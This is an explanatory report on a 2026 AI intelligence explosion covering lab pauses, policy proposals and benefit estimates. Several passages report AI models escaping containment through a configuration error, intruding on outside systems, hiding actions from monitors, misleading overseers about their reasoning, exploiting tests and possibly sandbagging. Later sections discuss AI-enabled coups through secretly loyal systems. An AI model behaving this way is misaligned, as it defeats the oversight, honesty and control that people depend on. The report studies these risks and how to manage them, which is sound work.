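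Meanwhile, OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger protection. On 7 August it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. *Research acceleration* reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the total computing power for this work fell by only about 2 per cent.

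The restriction therefore slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI, but researchers moved most of the chips to other projects. That may be fine if the other models are safer, but it is a problem if the goal is to slow AI progress as a whole, because the other projects could produce better algorithms that the company later uses on Astra's successors. The data cover one week at one company, so a longer or wider restriction might have a different effect.

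The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI made the pause public on 25 September, within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites, so early reports connected the pause to those incidents.

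OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited, since a very capable agent might manage a more difficult exploit.

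Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. This pause had also covered internal inference (the company's own use of its leading models), so it interrupted the self-improvement loop more directly than a pause in training alone would have. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. They show that OpenAI could stop part of its work quickly and accept the consequences, but not whether it would stop for six months, or with a rival about to overtake it.

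### Delays since October

On 28 September, OpenAI had also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The next public version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November, alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

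Withholding a model from the public can reduce misuse, but it doesn't slow the self-improvement loop if the company keeps using the model for research. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The article summarises Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some staff thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

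They worried that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its tests and get round its restrictions. They were also concerned that the most advanced internal models reportedly gave misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how widespread these views are. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with part of the criticism, telling Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

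On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects that include alignment.

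Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also about half the length of a three-month training run. The delay lengthens the generation time because it comes at the start of a new generation, and moving staff could slow capability research even while the chips are busy. But Anthropic can still use its existing models for research during the delay. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

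That fear of rivals has also changed Anthropic's formal commitments. In February 2026, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was meant for situations in which stopping would hurt the company, and a close race is the most likely of these.

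The November delay is evidence in the other direction, because Anthropic slowed down even though its rivals were close behind. But outsiders can rely less on a decision executives make at the time than on a rule announced in advance, because the executives may be under more pressure next time or may have been replaced.

### Outside checks on the companies

Outsiders helped bring several of the incidents to light. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Google disclosed its incidents only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it. There may be other incidents that neither the companies nor their victims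 have noticed, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to how common the problem is, and a rise might even mean that companies are looking harder. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of its own review.

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined OpenAI more closely in a pilot review. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities that the company's published figures would not have revealed, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

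Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines the critical capability levels, after deciding that Astra might have reached one of them. Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they understood the risks. But if a company can change a threshold just as its models reach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improves the rules or weakens them.

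Companies are also hard to compare, because Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads while OpenAI reports how long its agents run. Chan and colleagues describe voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and say existing mandatory rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. With that access, they could regrade some of the tasks behind the 26 per cent figure and check whether the chips freed by the delay in pretraining went to safety work or to other ways of making Claude more capable.

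## Proposals for pacing the explosion and sharing its power

Even perfect alignment wouldn't settle who should be able to give an AI orders, or how quickly its developer should build a successor. Outside evaluators could find out whether Claude does what Anthropic wants, but they couldn't settle those questions either. Suppose a chief executive tells an aligned system to hide a discovery from the company's board. The system can't obey the executive and also serve the board, so somebody must have decided in advance whose instructions come first. AI companies already make such decisions in documents they can rewrite, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

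The companies also choose how fast to go. A developer that spends two extra months on safety tests must itself bear the losses from the delay, whereas a disaster would harm billions of people who had no part in the decision. Its rivals may also overtake it in that time, so two developers could both go faster than either would like.

### Why two developers might both race

Imagine that developers A and B are both close to building superintelligence. Each can pace itself, which leaves time for safety work, or race. If they succeed, they share benefits worth 100 points. Each gets 50 if they go at the same speed, but a developer that races against a slower rival gets 80 and leaves the rival 20. A disaster leaves both with nothing. The risk of disaster is 10 per cent if both pace, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both race. (These numbers are invented, and other numbers could change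 the result.)

If both pace, each can expect 90 per cent of 50 points, or 45. The table gives the expected points for every combination, with A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

If B paces, A gets 64 points by racing and 45 by pacing. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 16 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and each expects 35 points, though each could have had 45 if both had paced.

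The dilemma depends on how bad the developers think a disaster would be. Whatever its rival does, a developer that races adds 19 points to its expected benefits and ten percentage points to the risk. Racing is worthwhile only if the developer counts a disaster as a loss of less than 190 points, which is nearly four times an equal share of the benefits. A developer that expected a disaster to kill everyone would presumably put the loss higher and slow down. It might still race if it thought its rival was much more careless, because winning could then seem safer. If each developer thinks this about the other, both will race and believe they are acting responsibly.

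Verification can change the choice. Suppose A and B agree to pace, each can inspect the other, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. If inspections catch cheating early four times in five, a developer that cheats gets 35 points in those cases and 64 in the rest. Its average is about 41, less than the 45 it would get by keeping the agreement. Catching about two cheats in three is enough to make cheating the worse choice. If a developer that was caught also lost 15 points, for example because suppliers cut off its chips, catching 44 per cent would be enough.

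Verification makes an agreement stable once it exists, but it may not get one started. If A expects B to race from the beginning, A still does better by racing. They have to slow down together, or one of them has to risk going first.

A large lead, however, can make pacing A's better choice whatever B does. Suppose A would get 80 points' worth of the benefits at equal speeds, 85 if only A raced and 75 if only B did. Multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, these give A an expected 72 points from pacing and 68 from racing if B paces, or 60 and 56 if B races. But B still gains a little by racing when A paces, so the risk falls only from 30 to 20 per cent, and A's lead shrinks as B catches up.

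Anthropic's revised safety policy, under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead, follows similar reasoning. But a company can't be sure of its lead without knowing what models its rivals are using in private.

### Auditors and mandatory reports

Chan and colleagues propose several tools that would give outsiders more knowledge or more control. They would start by placing independent auditors inside AI companies, which they compare to the inspectors that the American nuclear regulator bases at power plants and to the agency that supervises national banks. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company starts using a new model internally. Evaluating models at that stage would help with those never meant for release, such as OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face incident.

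Auditors would need comparable figures from every company. Chan and colleagues suggest mandatory reports on how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would help economists estimate r. Companies would also report whether AI systems take part in important research decisions, who supervises those systems, and what has gone wrong.

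Even a count of incidents needs a common definition. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. A regulator that received only the totals couldn't tell whether a company reported more incidents because its agents were more dangerous or because its staff were more thorough.

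Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules either to companies at the frontier of automated research or to those whose systems pass some fixed level of ability. If the rules cover only the leaders, another company could reach the same dangerous level a year later without an auditor. A fixed level would cover that company too, but as the technology spread, it might eventually cover hundreds of small companies that add little to the risk.

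Auditors may also come to depend on the company for access, or find its research too difficult to follow. An auditor who finds a serious problem can't do much unless somebody has the authority to stop the work.

### How a speed limit could work

A speed limit would cap how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period. Chan and colleagues don't specify a measure or a number, so a regulator would have to choose both. One possible measure is algorithmic efficiency, which a company can track by how much computation it needs to reach a fixed test score. Another is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. According to Chan and colleagues, this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. At ten times that pace, it would double about every nine days.

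If a regulator limited efficiency growth to twice today's pace, the limit would first slow developers down after nine and a half months, on the assumptions behind Chan and colleagues' estimate that progress would be ten times as fast after 17 months. The first 370-fold rise in efficiency would take about 25 months instead of 17, and the next would take about 22 months instead of less than two. The limit would therefore delay progress much more later on than at first, if it still worked by then. This calculation ignores generation time, which would slow progress especially without the limit.

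Embedded auditors could check the company's measurements and report them to the regulator. If progress went over the limit, the regulator might forbid the next training run, delay the company's internal use of a finished model, or reduce the number of chips available to automated researchers. Cutting the number of chips would probably work fastest, because the researchers may be finding improvements every day.

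Such a limit could fail in several ways. As Chan and colleagues point out, good test scores don't always lead to real productivity gains, so the regulator might slow down a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. A company could also keep its scores low on the official tests while improving its models in other respects, and a model that recognised the tests might deliberately do badly.

A regulator would also have to act on forecasts, because developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have at least partly trained it. Researchers could save up discoveries and apply them all as soon as the limit allowed, which would produce the sudden jump that the limit was meant to prevent. To stop this, the regulator would have to restrict the research as well as the finished models.

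Inspectors could count chips more easily than ideas, but a chip count wouldn't reveal a software-driven explosion, which needs no extra chips. They would need to know what the chips were being used for, especially how many were running automated researchers.

A government could also abuse the limit. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let it slow every company except one it favoured. Clear criteria and the right to appeal to a court would make this harder, though the explosion might be over before the court ruled.

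### Shutdown and isolation

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in an emergency without turning off a whole data centre. Officials will hesitate to shut down a building that may also be serving hospitals or banks. People would need to rehearse the procedure, since OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026. The switch should also be inaccessible to the AI agents it is meant to stop.

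They also suggest keeping some automated research on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. This would make it harder for an agent to escape or for a thief to copy a model. But research agents often need outside software and data, so isolation would slow them down and give companies a reason to make exceptions.

### Agreements between countries

National rules do little about a foreign rival, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments negotiate agreements to pace AI. They also recommend that governments develop verification methods before they need them, so that no country has to slow down on trust alone. Governments need to prepare early because, as in the race example, both sides have a reason to cheat on an agreement without verification.

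The prospect of an intelligence explosion could also start a conflict before anyone builds a superintelligence. A country might fear that a rival's small lead in AI would soon become a decisive military advantage, and attack or threaten the rival while it still could. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, make clear how they would deter one another from suddenly expanding automated research, and practise with war games. Clear warnings can prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, but they can also commit a government to a dangerous response, so the content of a warning matters as much as its clarity.

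### Pacing, prohibition and pressing ahead

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The race example suggests why, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but the other two steps work only if its rivals take part. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break US antitrust law.

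*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's idea. They give up little by supporting it until somebody proposes a specific limit.

Signatories of an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had gone further. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed, and later joined Chan in recommending ways to pace AI. The positions are compatible, because someone can want both a ban on superintelligence and limits on how fast the systems leading up to it are developed.

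A prohibition is easier to explain than a speed limit and leaves companies less room to bargain over numbers. But a developer may not know before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent, so an enforceable ban would have to forbid an earlier, less dangerous stage of development. The condition of scientific agreement is also hard to meet, because researchers would need evidence about systems close to superintelligence, and the ban might prevent them from building any.

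Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban the development and use of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

The calls intensified in November, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence. He wrote that the industry should leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a similar halt with China.

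President Trump rejects such restrictions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good" while acknowledging that some bad elements need watching. He has also argued that the United States can't allow China to take the lead. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president likewise preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Others oppose delay mainly because people would have to wait longer for the medical and economic benefits.

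The argument about China is strong against slowing down alone when the two countries are close in AI and neither can see what the other is doing, but it is much weaker against an agreement with inspections. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, replied that China is worried about the same risks and that giving up on diplomacy early is "a loser attitude". He may be too hopeful about what China would accept, but an American government would have to negotiate to find out.

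The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the risk comes from the people who control the software. On her view, a speed limit aimed at superintelligence would not address this risk, but rules about who may use AI for surveillance or policing could still help.

A pause and a speed limit would both require reliable inspections and a way to stop dangerous work. Governments could start building these before deciding how much to slow down. The choice between the two depends mostly on whether extra time would solve alignment. A speed limit is the better option if a few more years of research would probably be enough, but it would only postpone disaster if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence at any speed.

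### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The American government's main steps in 2026 were voluntary for companies, and none limited how fast AI could advance.

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, he and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

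The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to test it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own evaluators. The accord also doesn't help the companies verify one another's pace, so it doesn't resolve the race between them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

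The accord could still become more important than it looks. Its text allows for turning the measures into law later, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a responsible company, including companies that never signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by then.

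On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Arnold & Porter note that the order places no obligations on companies and that, for now, the two terms mean the same thing in federal law. An American official who talks about Super Intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. The order also gave a White House adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt one. A definition might matter a great deal to a law that banned or limited the technology.

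Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, CBS News reported. Crowell & Moring describe it as a body to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues consider these reporting rules inadequate for tracking research inside companies.

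Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new dialogue between the United States and China would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims Scott Bessent described before a summit in Shenzhen: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

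Among other measures, Chan and colleagues recommend an incident channel, which could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis. An agreement to pace AI would require much more. The United States and China would have to decide what to limit and let each other check compliance, while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### How a small group could seize power

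Governments could pace an explosion and still leave one group in control of the result. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an old protection against dictatorship. Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and these people can refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need them.

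They describe three ways this could happen. A leader might replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to the leader. A developer might hide a secret loyalty in a system that an army or ministry later adopts. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into other computers. In all these cases, the AI could be perfectly aligned with the people who planned the coup.

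The best reply is that other people will have capable AI too. Courts, newspapers and rival companies could use it to detect a plot, and armed forces could use it to resist one. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a four-month lead is rarely enough to overpower everyone else.

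An intelligence explosion weakens this reply. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The followers might also speed up and shorten the delay, but a leader that kept its best models secret could lengthen it. Slower progress keeps the leader within reach of its rivals, which is a separate reason to pace AI.

Spreading AI widely is risky because the same systems could help terrorists. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend better defences against misuse, along with giving citizens and civil society access to AI that can detect and challenge abuses. They also want AI systems used by governments to obey the law, and suggest publishing key information about how those systems should behave. An AI soldier that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the lost protection, but it would help less if the leader had already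 captured the legislature and could make the orders lawful.

Some safety plans would make a coup easier. If governments merged all advanced AI work into one closely guarded project, its developers would no longer race each other, but its leaders would have no rivals to hold them back. Keeping several companies, with auditors in each, would avoid this unchecked power but make the pace harder to control.

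### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger, in which people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies take account of ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in important roles would lose to one that didn't. Governments might come to depend on taxes on AI companies rather than on wages, and would then have less reason to listen to voters who contributed little.

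Losses in one area could then lead to losses in another. For instance, a richer AI industry could spend more on lobbying and get laws that helped it replace more workers. Each step might look reasonable at the time. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since many of their governments can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a strong democracy, perhaps because it had good institutions before it found the oil.

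The natural reply is that people would still have votes and property, and aligned AI systems would help them use both. A good AI adviser would warn its users that they were losing influence and help them organise. Chan and colleagues mention research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic discussions. If people controlled such systems, it is unclear why they would accept their own decline.

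This is a good objection to the strongest version of the argument, in which people inevitably lose all influence, but it is less convincing about the period before then. People often see a collective problem clearly but fail to solve it because each gains by carrying on, as the two developers do in the race example. Many people also own very little, so they would have only their votes once their work had lost its value. The objection is most convincing if ownership of AI and access to good advice are widely shared while workers can still bargain.

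Pacing would help against gradual disempowerment, but less than it would against a coup. Extra time lets voters and legislatures respond, but companies have the same incentive to replace people with AI however fast it improves. A lasting solution would need to change who receives the income from AI and what influence citizens have when nobody needs their work.

### Which problems can wait for a superintelligence

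*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence, but not others. Those who think alignment is the only serious problem say that people could ask such a system how to share power, prevent coups and govern the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

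Under their test, a problem can safely wait only if it meets three conditions. It must not arrive before a superintelligence can help with it. The chance to deal with it well must not disappear before then, even if the problem itself comes later. And acting now must not affect when people get superintelligent help or how they use it.

Applied to some of the problems they discuss, the test would probably give these results:

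| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an AI takeover | No | People need an aligned system before they can ask it for help. |
| Defending against engineered viruses | Mostly not | AI could help someone design a virus well before it became superintelligent, and vaccine factories take time to build. |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | No | The group would decide what the superintelligence worked on and whom it advised. |
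| Deciding what rights AI systems should have | Partly | Better advice may come later, but companies could by then depend on arrangements that are hard to undo. |
| Dividing the resources of space | Partly | The details can wait, but countries may agree more easily while none of them knows who will get there first. |
| Finding cures for most diseases | Yes | Patients would suffer from the delay, but a later cure would work just as well. |

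Today, neither the United States nor China can be sure which of them will lead in AI in five years, so both have some reason to promise that the winner will share the benefits and respect the loser's independence. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from that promise. A superintelligence might later write a better agreement than today's diplomats could, but it couldn't restore the uncertainty that would have made the leading country willing to sign.

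## Estimates of the benefits and of the cost of delay

If a cure arrives five years late, people it could have saved will have died. The harm done by slowing an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how large the benefits would be and how soon they would reach people. The two fullest cases for large, early benefits come from Amodei, who asked what limits biologists' progress, and from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who compared the growth of AI and human research effort.

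### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argued that extra intelligence stops helping once something else runs short, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. For example, biologists must wait for cells to grow, and particle physicists can't choose between their theories without more data.

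Amodei was still very optimistic about biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He noted that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came late. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. At ten times the usual rate, biologists would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei was very sceptical that they could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

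This evidence comes from looking back at successes. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets money, equipment and good students, which make a second more likely regardless of skill. The CRISPR example is stronger evidence, because the main facts had been in print for years and a tireless reader might have connected them.

Amodei expected the compressed century to bring the prevention or cure of nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, and lifespans of about 150 years. By his figures, cancer death rates are falling by about 2 per cent a year, which would cut them by about 87 per cent over a century. He thought a reduction of 95 per cent or more was possible, but that would take nearly 150 years at the present pace. The lifespan forecast has less support. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century mainly because fewer children died, as he acknowledged, but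 doubling it again would require slowing ageing.

Amodei thought this kind of AI could arrive as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer. At the end of 2026, no publicly known system meets his full definition. The best models prove new theorems, but Opus 4.8 failed at open-ended research when Kirgis and colleagues tested it. His forecast of benefits could still be right, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when such a system exists. If one appeared at the start of 2027, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037.

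### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse reached a similar conclusion without relying on any one science. They estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so AI research effort would grow about 600 times as fast. This difference matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort will grow at nearly the AI rate.

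MacAskill and Moorhouse then calculated that making a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year. Ten times as many researchers would not be enough, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and ideas would get harder to find. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, duplication alone would raise the number needed to about 46 times as many.

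Their forecasts clear that bar easily:

| | Growth in AI research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | about 1.9-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed if experiments and equipment hold research back | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative forecast, with no larger training runs and no software feedback loop | 5-fold | about 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive forecast, with a software feedback loop | 25-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

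Part of this argument has held up well since March 2025. It relied on a trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months, and Chan and colleagues now put the doubling time at about three months. But the argument's measure of research effort is calculated from prices and numbers of chips, and doesn't count discoveries.

The second row of the table is the most doubtful. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied the required effort by only about ten, reasoning that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually run laboratories with robots. This assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, increasing the amount of thinking ten-million-fold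 may achieve little more than increasing it a thousand-fold.

They also argued that total progress depends on the average across all fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine made none. That may be true, but a century of progress in mathematics would do little for a patient with Alzheimer's disease, and the benefits people most want come from fields in which experiments are slow.

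### One drug and its trials

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for research and six for trials in patients. Faster research shortens only the first part:

| | Research | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Research infinitely fast | none | 6 years | 6 years |
| Research ten times as fast, trials in two years | 0.4 years | 2 years | 2.4 years |
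| Research ten times as fast, trials in one year | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years |

Making research ten times as fast saves 3.6 years, and making it infinitely fast saves four. So even the most capable superintelligence would bring the drug to patients less than five months sooner than a system that did research ten times as fast. Shortening the trials would save much more time.

Amodei thinks AI can shorten clinical trials. He accepts that bureaucracy slows them, but attributes much of the delay to the weakness of most drugs. A typical cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell its effect from chance. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked five times as well would need only about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei expects drugs that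 work very well to take about a year from start to finish. He also hopes that better cell and animal models will predict what happens in people, so that fewer trials fail.

COVID vaccines became available quickly partly because the disease was spreading so fast that trials could show a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months, and because governments paid for factories before the results were in. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to be taken many years before symptoms would appear. A more effective drug could be tested on fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether those patients became ill. Drugs against ageing have the same problem, and Amodei says researchers would need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows early on whether ageing has slowed. They would first have to confirm that the biomarker predicts how long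 people live.

Still, long trials delay each drug without necessarily reducing the number that arrive. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them side by side, patients would wait 6.4 years for the first new drugs and then get them at ten times the old rate. If one drug in ten now survives its trials and AI raised that to one in two by finding better candidates, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Long trials are therefore a strong objection to forecasts of sudden cures, but a much weaker one to Amodei's forecast for a whole decade.

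### Weak links

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, and expect the last two to take decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals, banks and courts have extra reason to be cautious, because their mistakes can ruin lives.

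This argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for research. An AI company can change how its laboratory works in a week, and a new firm where AI systems did most of the work would have no old habits to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain a tool under human control, so their timetable doesn't cover the case where a superintelligence manages the adoption.

Economists call the slowest necessary parts of a process its weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated how much they would hold research back. About a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings, and two-thirds to people. In his central example, if the machine tasks became infinitely productive while people kept doing the rest, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the machine tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast,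 and spending the freed money on the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again. If AI could take over only half of the machine tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over the human tasks and does them extremely well:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
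| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| About half | 10 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

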